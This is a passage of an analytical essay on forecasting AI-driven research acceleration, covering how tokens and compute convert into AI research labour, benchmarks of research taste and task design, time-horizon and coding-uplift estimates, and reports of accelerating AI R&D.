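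Research spending is another clue to how much labour matters. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the last dollar spent on each input brings the same gain. Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's share of the budget then equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third for labour, working 30 times as fast would make progress only 30^(1/3) = 3.1 times as fast, less than half of AI 2027's figure. However, budgets probably understate the value of speed, which companies can't get by hiring more researchers.

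### When to spend chips on thinking

AI systems that do research run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. This doesn't seem to have crowded out experiments so far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had many more chips by then. OpenAI adds that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

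A company should move chips from experiments to thinking as long as the gain exceeds the loss from running fewer experiments. Suppose 5% of its research chips run AI researchers and 95% run experiments. Moving 0.05% of all research chips to thinking increases thinking compute by 1% and reduces experiment compute by about 0.05%. The move is worthwhile if 1% more thinking adds more than a nineteenth as much progress as 1% more experiments. Once the split is half and half, 1% more thinking has to add more progress than 1% more experiments.

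If progress rises as thinking compute to the power b and experiment compute to the power a, the best share for thinking is

b / (a + b)

AI 2027's estimates imply that a is about 0.43 and that b is about 0.32 when the chips run more copies. The best share for AI researchers is then about 43%. The company in AI 2027 uses only 5% of its compute for AI researchers, but that is a share of all its compute, including the chips that train models and serve customers.

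If the company instead uses the chips to let each copy think for longer, b shrinks in proportion to the time elasticity β. When an agent's score curve is flat, b and β are both zero, and any additional chip should go to experiments or to a different task. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of the companies' research spending goes on inference, so nobody outside the companies can check how close they are to the best split.

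### Learning more from each experiment

If a researcher can learn as much from half as many experiments, the company has in effect twice the experiment compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model or person being tested chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for everyone, which keeps coding ability from affecting the comparison.

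Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing, within 120 hours of elapsed time. The models could write unlimited tokens in that time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. A model that needs 20 chip-hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

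Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 chip-hours to match what the best expert achieved with 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. But its score at the end of the 40 hours was only 14% higher than the expert's. Much of its advantage was in reaching a good result sooner.

Thinking more saved experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at several levels of reasoning effort, and its multiplier rose from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. They also built a version that had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On the six problems compared, it was 1.38 times as efficient with compute as the ordinary maximum setting, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no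 gain. This version often predicted results numerically, decided beforehand what would make it stop an experiment, and read more of the literature.

The AI Futures Model leaves this effect out, but at least on these problems, taste has a score curve of its own.

Whether the additional thinking is worth its price depends on the size of the experiments. An ordinary run at maximum effort cost about $260, including $100 for the chip. The version that had to keep thinking cost about $400, but at 1.38 times the efficiency it would match the ordinary run after 29 chip-hours. If the spending was even, it would have cost about $290 by then. A company would pay $56 more for the models and save $28 on the chip. If every experiment needed more than about two chips instead of one, the chip savings would exceed the extra spending on models. Frontier experiments need far more than two, so even a modest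 gain in efficiency could justify a lot of thinking, provided the result carries over to that scale.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results may not carry over fully to other research, because their problems have clear scores that take minutes to calculate and few research questions do. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop isn't statistically significant. They also supplied the research problems, so they didn't test whether a model can choose a good one. None of the 540 model solutions they classified, and none of the experts' solutions, contained a component new to the literature.

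The models could also be careless with evidence. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

If a model could predict results reliably, it could skip most experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments from their main runs, giving each model the plan for an experiment and the earlier scores from the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive forecast, which repeats the last score, and the minimum error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

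### Results that an agent has to measure

Writing training tasks for another model shows how hard such prediction can be. An AI learns little from a task it always solves or never solves, so the difficulty has to be right. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an existing task and records of six attempts at it by a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent had to write a new task that tested the same weaknesses, and could earn points only if the target model then solved the new task one to four times in six attempts.

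With 45 minutes per task, the best agent scored 0.184 out of 1. The agents could identify the target model's weaknesses from the records, and the tasks that passed the other checks covered most of them. But between 75% and 85% of each agent's tasks were too easy or too hard. Agents could measure a draft's difficulty by calling the target model while they worked, but 45 minutes left little time to do so.

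With 180 minutes, the best agent's score rose to 0.541, because it had time to run tests whose results it couldn't work out by reasoning. The agent would probably have gained much less from the same number of additional tokens without access to the target model. A forecaster looking at a chart of score against running time would see strong returns to longer runs and might easily credit them to longer thinking.

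Luo and colleagues also found that the longer runs hardly changed the cost of a usable task. Four separate 45-minute runs would score 0.74 in total, compared with 0.541 for one 180-minute run. However, a task from a longer run is much more likely to be usable.

### Better researchers or more of them

When experiments are scarce, a company gains more from choosing them well. To estimate how much, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to imagine two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the median researcher and one where everyone was as good as the best. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the second version, with better choice of experiments accounting for a factor of 3.25.

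A real company already has some excellent researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that making all of them excellent would yield only half of the 6.25-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, or √6.25 = 2.5. This is one of the factors behind their multiplier of 25. They also believe that an AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people, because they see no sharp diminishing returns at the top of the human range. That claim extends far beyond human ability, and eight guesses about differences between colleagues are weak evidence for it.

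In the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, research taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On Jaffe and Sherburn's problems, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025 (interval 3.1 to 8.8). If the rest of research taste improves at the same rate, Kokotajlo's setting probably has taste improving too slowly.

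Davidson instead converts ability into an equivalent number of parallel copies. As an illustration, he supposes that raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation makes research 1.5 times as fast, as does tripling their number, and that each further standard deviation has the same effect. Someone who makes research 10 times as fast is then 5.7 standard deviations above average and counts as 3^5.7, or about 500, average researchers.

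Cunningham and colleagues use a similar exchange rate to set γ, the exponent on capability in their count of effective researchers. They choose a range of 0.15 to 0.3, based on estimates of how much extra inference can make up for less training. Each point on the Epoch index then increases the effective workforce by 16% to 35%, and a model that is ten points better is worth between 4.5 and 20 copies of the old one. They warn that these estimates are out of date and combine studies of different tasks and models.

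One objection to all such conversions is that an exceptional researcher may do work that no number of average ones could. A commenter on Davidson's work argued that a few months into a takeoff, the best AI might make discoveries each month that no number of people working in parallel could make in a month. Each new AI that is smarter than anyone before it might also find ideas that are easy for it and nearly impossible for everyone else. Past data on how quickly ideas get harder to find would then be a poor guide.

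Davidson agrees that 500 average researchers couldn't replace an exceptional one. His model makes two unrealistic assumptions, that greater ability is equivalent to more copies and that additional copies never stop being useful, and he hopes they roughly cancel out. The forecast can still be right if each gain in ability speeds up research by the same factor. He also accepts that each gain might speed up research more above the human range, and suggests looking for signs of this by comparing the tenth-best researcher, rather than the median, with the best.

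This is a reasonable defence as long as the copies are only a unit of account. It fails if a forecaster also limits how many copies a company can use, as Trammell does, and applies the limit to the converted total. That would cap the value of better judgement, even though the limit is meant to account only for crowding and coordination. The limit should apply to the copies that actually run.

The conversion rate remains uncertain. Davidson calculated that his median settings make researchers' progress 4 times as fast for every tenfold increase in effective training compute. When he instead combined AI 2027's survey of eight researchers with Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates weaker from stronger experts, he got 2.2 times. That figure may be too low, because Greenblatt assumes that some of the compute goes into more copies and faster thinking. Over a thousandfold increase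 in effective compute, the two rates give speed-ups of 64 times and about 11 times.

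## How much the forecasts change when the conversion changes

A company with more computing power for its AI researchers can make each run longer or start more runs. Most takeoff models have an exponent for the number of runs (the parallelization exponent λ) but none for their length. A formula with both exponents shows when the choice between longer runs and more runs matters.

### Longer runs or more runs

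The formula is an illustration and doesn't come from any published forecast. Suppose a company divides a budget of B tokens into runs of x tokens, which gives B/x runs. Each run completes a project that would take a person h hours, where h rises as x^β. A project of h hours is worth h^γ. The runs combine with exponent λ, so at a λ of 0.5 a hundred runs are worth ten times as much as one. Leaving out constants,

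output = (B/x)^λ · x^(βγ) = B^λ · x^(βγ − λ)

Here γ measures how a project's value grows with its length, and is unrelated to the γ that Cunningham and colleagues use for capability. If γ is 1, a 100-hour project is worth ten times as much as a 10-hour one. If γ is above 1, the longer project is worth more than ten times as much, perhaps because some findings come only after weeks of connected work. If γ is below 1, the later hours of a project add less than the earlier ones.

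Doubling the length of every run multiplies the value of each by 2^(βγ), but it halves the number of runs, which divides output by 2^λ. Longer runs therefore increase output if βγ is greater than λ and reduce it if βγ is smaller.

With the AI Futures Model's λ of 0.5 and a γ of 1, longer runs raise output only if β is above 0.5. The available values of β fall on both sides of that threshold. The frontier horizons from AISI imply a β of about 0.65, so doubling the length of runs raises output by 11%. Greenblatt guesses a β of one third for work beyond a model's linear range, in which case doubling the length lowers output by 11%. A company that makes its runs 100 times too short in the first case, or 100 times too long in the second, loses about half its output.

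If β falls as runs get longer, the company should lengthen them as long as 1% more tokens per run adds more value (γβ%) than it costs in lost runs (λ%). The best length is where

β = λ/γ

For example, β might be 1 up to 10 million tokens and eight hours of human work, and one third after that. This curve fits AISI's frontier horizons. With a budget of a billion tokens, a λ of 0.5 and a γ of 1, the company has these options:

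| Tokens per run | Number of runs | Human hours per run | Output in hours, after the discount for parallel runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.08 | 8 |
| 2.5 million | 400 | 2 | 40 |
| 10 million | 100 | 8 | 80 |
| 50 million | 20 | 13.7 | 61 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37 | 37 |

The best plan is to let every agent work to the end of its linear range and use the rest of the budget to run more copies. With a bend this sharp, this plan is best for any λ/γ between one third and 1, so the company wouldn't need to know either exponent precisely.

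The value of λ is a weak point in this calculation. Forecasters chose 0.5 for coding labour, where engineers work on different parts of the same software. Copies that all attempt one problem probably lose more by working in parallel, which favours longer runs, while copies on unrelated problems may lose almost nothing. If λ is 1, short runs are better unless βγ is above 1.

Nobody has measured γ. In the NanoGPT contest, each further 1% of speed-up took people about the same number of hours, even as the record improved. That would fit a γ near 1, but those hours went into many separate contributions rather than one long project. The tipping point depends heavily on γ. At a γ of 0.7 it rises to 0.71, so even AISI's figure of 0.65 favours short runs. At a γ of 1.6 it falls to 0.31, so even Greenblatt's figure of one third favours long runs.

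To see what this does to a forecast, suppose a company gets 100 times the inference compute and no extra compute for experiments. In the AI Futures Model, serial labour then rises tenfold however the company uses the extra tokens. The table compares this with putting all the extra tokens into longer runs, again with a γ of 1. The last column uses the model's formula for experiment throughput, with equal weights on labour and compute:

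| Use of the extra compute | Increase in serial labour | Increase in experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Longer runs, β = 1 | 100-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Longer runs, β = 0.65 | 20-fold | 3.8-fold |
| More copies, λ = 0.5 | 10-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Longer runs, β = 1/3 | 4.6-fold | 2.1-fold |

When experiment compute is scarce, the conversion has much less effect. Serial labour differs 22-fold between the first and last rows, but throughput differs only about 3-fold. A β below 0.5 wouldn't lower the forecast at all if the company could use more copies instead, which it can do only if the work divides into short projects.

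### The tokens in a researcher-month

Some research projects may not divide that way. To estimate what a month of connected work would cost, a forecaster can start from AISI's frontier horizon of 14 hours at 50 million tokens and extend it to a working month of 170 hours:

tokens = 50 million × (170/14)^(1/β)

The table adds the cost and running time, based on the run in which Claude Opus 4.6 used 100 million tokens in about ten hours for $80:

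| β | Tokens for a 170-hour month | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 billion | $490 | 2.5 days |
| 0.65 | 2.3 billion | $1,900 | 10 days |
| 1/3 | 90 billion | $72,000 | 1 year |

A person's month of work costs $25,500 at $150 an hour. The agent does the same work for about a fiftieth of that at a β of 1, but for nearly three times that amount at a β of one third. The time it needs also rises from a few days to a year, so at the lowest β a company couldn't use agents for such projects even if tokens were free.

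The size of the AI workforce changes as much as the cost. If a working month takes a person 30 calendar days, the 10 trillion tokens a day that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI would replace about 500,000 people at a β of 1, 130,000 at 0.65, and 3,400 at one third, which is fewer than the 4,000 human researchers in the earlier example. All three figures are probably too low, because AISI's token counts include text that the model reads, which chips process faster than text that the model writes, but this doesn't affect the ratios between them.

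These differences disappear if the month's work divides into twelve 14-hour projects. Each project then takes 50 million tokens, so the total is about 0.6 billion whatever β is. Much of the disagreement about returns to long thinking is therefore about how much research can be split into pieces that take a day or two.

The starting horizon, at 50 million tokens, is an extrapolation. The longest task in the cyber suite takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI, and the strongest models solve the longest tasks nearly every time, so the upper error bars on their horizons are wide. If the true horizon at 50 million tokens were 28 hours, reaching a month would take half as many tokens if β is 1 and an eighth as many if β is one third. The data also come from narrow cyber tasks at 80% reliability. Agents can usually tell whether an attack has worked, whereas a researcher may not know for weeks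 whether an idea was good.

A software benchmark supports the higher values of β. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. Extending the 14-hour horizon to a billion tokens gives 280 hours at a β of 1, 98 hours at 0.65 and 38 hours at one third. Only the first two amount to weeks of work. However, an agent on MirrorCode can check its version against the existing program. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget, so β there is zero and more tokens would not help.

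### Which assumptions move the published forecasts

None of the published tests varies the conversion directly, because none of the models has a score curve. In the AI Futures Model, the closest substitute is an assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. The argument about Kokotajlo's two lines affects the forecast through this assumption, because the horizon can become infinite only if the doublings keep getting easier. METR found that changing the assumption could move the date when AI can do all of a company's coding from 2028 to 2049.

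The horizon AI needs for this milestone is also a judgement. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered it from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists this among the reasons his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the horizon doubles every four months, lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by about six months.

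Once AI does all the coding, adding coding labour helps less because experiment compute limits what it can achieve. The speed of takeoff then depends mostly on research taste: how much better the best researchers are than the median, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how fast ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's settings from December 2025, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. An error in converting tokens into coding labour would therefore mostly affect the forecast for the period before takeoff and for the early stages of takeoff.

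Takeoff also lasts longer if it starts later, because the forecasters expect computing power to grow more slowly in later years. In one test with a slower horizon trend, AI could do all the coding by January 2040 but didn't become superintelligent until March 2044.

Some delays don't shrink when AI thinks faster or for longer. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better methods. The August revision simulates the leading company's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters also allowed for serial bottlenecks that nobody has thought of by setting a six-month minimum, in a random quarter of the simulations, for the step from full coding automation to AI that matches top experts at almost all cognitive work.

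Davidson and Houlden also tested the effect of retraining, by assuming that training runs must take half as long whenever progress doubles in speed. Shortening the runs uses up software improvements that would otherwise have made the AI more capable. If progress would have doubled in speed after five doublings of software efficiency, it takes six with the shorter runs. The assumption changed none of their main probabilities by more than two percentage points. One reason is that when progress slows, the company can train for longer, which softens the slowdown.

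Their main result is a 57% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year. They put the chance of at least ten years at 18%. To show what drives these results, they varied the returns to research effort, r, and two other parameters one at a time. If the initial speed-up is twice as large, everything happens twice as fast. Progress accelerates for longer if the limits of software, which they put 6 to 16 factors of ten away, are more distant.

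In their model, three years of progress takes about ten months with median settings. If each research task needed ten times as many tokens as they assumed, AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would finish work only 3 times as fast. Because labour has an exponent of 0.5, the initial speed-up would fall by a factor of √10, from 8 to 2.5, and the same progress would take 31 months. If the company could instead keep the original speed by running a tenth as many copies, the speed-up would fall only to 4 and the progress would take 20 months.

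A constant error in the conversion changes how fast the takeoff goes but doesn't change r, so it doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. But r will be wrong if the error changes from one model to the next. For example, if each new model needs fewer tokens for the same research, the saving is itself a software improvement, and a forecaster who overlooks it will set r too low.

In METR's simpler model, the date by which AI automates 99% of AI research depends most on d, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and on how much better AI has to become to automate more tasks. The relative importance of labour and compute has little effect because both grow quickly in the model. Setting d to 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median date only from 2032 to 2034.

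Longer thinking would affect that model's forecast by letting AI do tasks it would otherwise fail. Suppose a company raises its AI spending per task from 3% of the human cost to 60%, which pays for 20 times as many tokens. With an m of 1.4 in *GATE*'s formula for trading inference against training, this is equivalent to 8.5 times as much training (20^(1/1.4)). METR's model starts with effective compute growing about 13-fold a year, so the extra thinking brings automation forward by about ten months. The company gets this gain only once, since raising spending another 20-fold would cost far more than hiring people.

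### Coding uplift as a measure

A forecaster can use coding uplift, which measures how much faster a company's engineers already work with AI, instead of calculating the conversion from tokens. This one figure includes the effects of long runs, parallel copies, failed attempts and time spent checking.

In the simplest version of the August 2026 forecast, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially until uplift reaches 20, when AI can do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median is an uplift of 2 today, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table applies the same rule to other published estimates of current uplift:

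| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | AI can do all the coding in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Varying the estimate across its whole range moves the date by about two and a half years, compared with 21 years for the assumption about time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. These smaller shifts are a good reason to prefer uplift for predicting when AI will take over coding.

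The estimates themselves are poor. METR's experiment, which produced the two lowest figures, probably underestimates uplift because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes problems with this kind of trial. Its newer data nevertheless suggest that recent models speed developers up, whereas early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. The estimate of 4 comes from Anthropic employees judging their own work. A similar survey by METR gave about 2, and METR urges caution with both results.

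Productivity gains can also be estimated by counting code instead of relying on self-reports. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, but the extra code may be less valuable than the code they would have written anyway. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

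Even a perfect measure of uplift would leave out much of what a takeoff forecast needs. Uplift doesn't show how many tokens the engineers used, so it can't show whether ten times as many would help. It also doesn't show how much labour the AI could supply without the engineers. If AI does half the tasks and the engineers put all their time into the other half, they work twice as fast, whether the AI could do its half ten times as fast as people or a thousand times. This difference matters only once AI can do the other half too, which is when the takeoff begins.

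AI can also provide a high uplift without being able to replace anyone. According to METR, the Anthropic report with the fourfold estimate also includes a survey in which only 4 of 18 respondents thought Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the software around it. The others may have found the model very useful while still supplying the judgement it lacked.

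### Faster progress and its causes

Forecasters can also look at the speed of AI progress itself, which includes any gains from better research as well as faster coding. METR estimated this speed for Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

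A forecaster can't convert this speed-up into an amount of AI labour without knowing what else changed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 · compute^0.45. If only labour grew, it had to rise 3.5-fold to double the speed of progress. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If both inputs grew equally, each only had to double, and labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Tadepalli gives METR's estimate of AI's share as 80%, and 55% of that is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI labour explains less than half of the acceleration.

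Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. But this can't show how much AI labour contributed either, because two years of human research and a delayed increase in training compute may have produced gains at the same time, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*.

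The cause of the acceleration matters for the takeoff as well as for its starting date. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks people who doubt that AI labour caused the acceleration should become more optimistic about the last step, because something else, perhaps new training methods such as reinforcement learning, must have made progress easier. In a later version, Davidson adds that it is unclear whether the speed-up came from better coding help, from AI doing research better or from something else.

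Davidson also takes the doubling as evidence against the strictest views about compute bottlenecks, though not against bottlenecks that appear later. This inference is right if labour alone caused the doubling, because with ρ at −1 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of research. But if labour and experiment compute both doubled, research with constant returns to scale would go twice as fast at any value of ρ, so the doubling wouldn't show how well labour can replace experiments.
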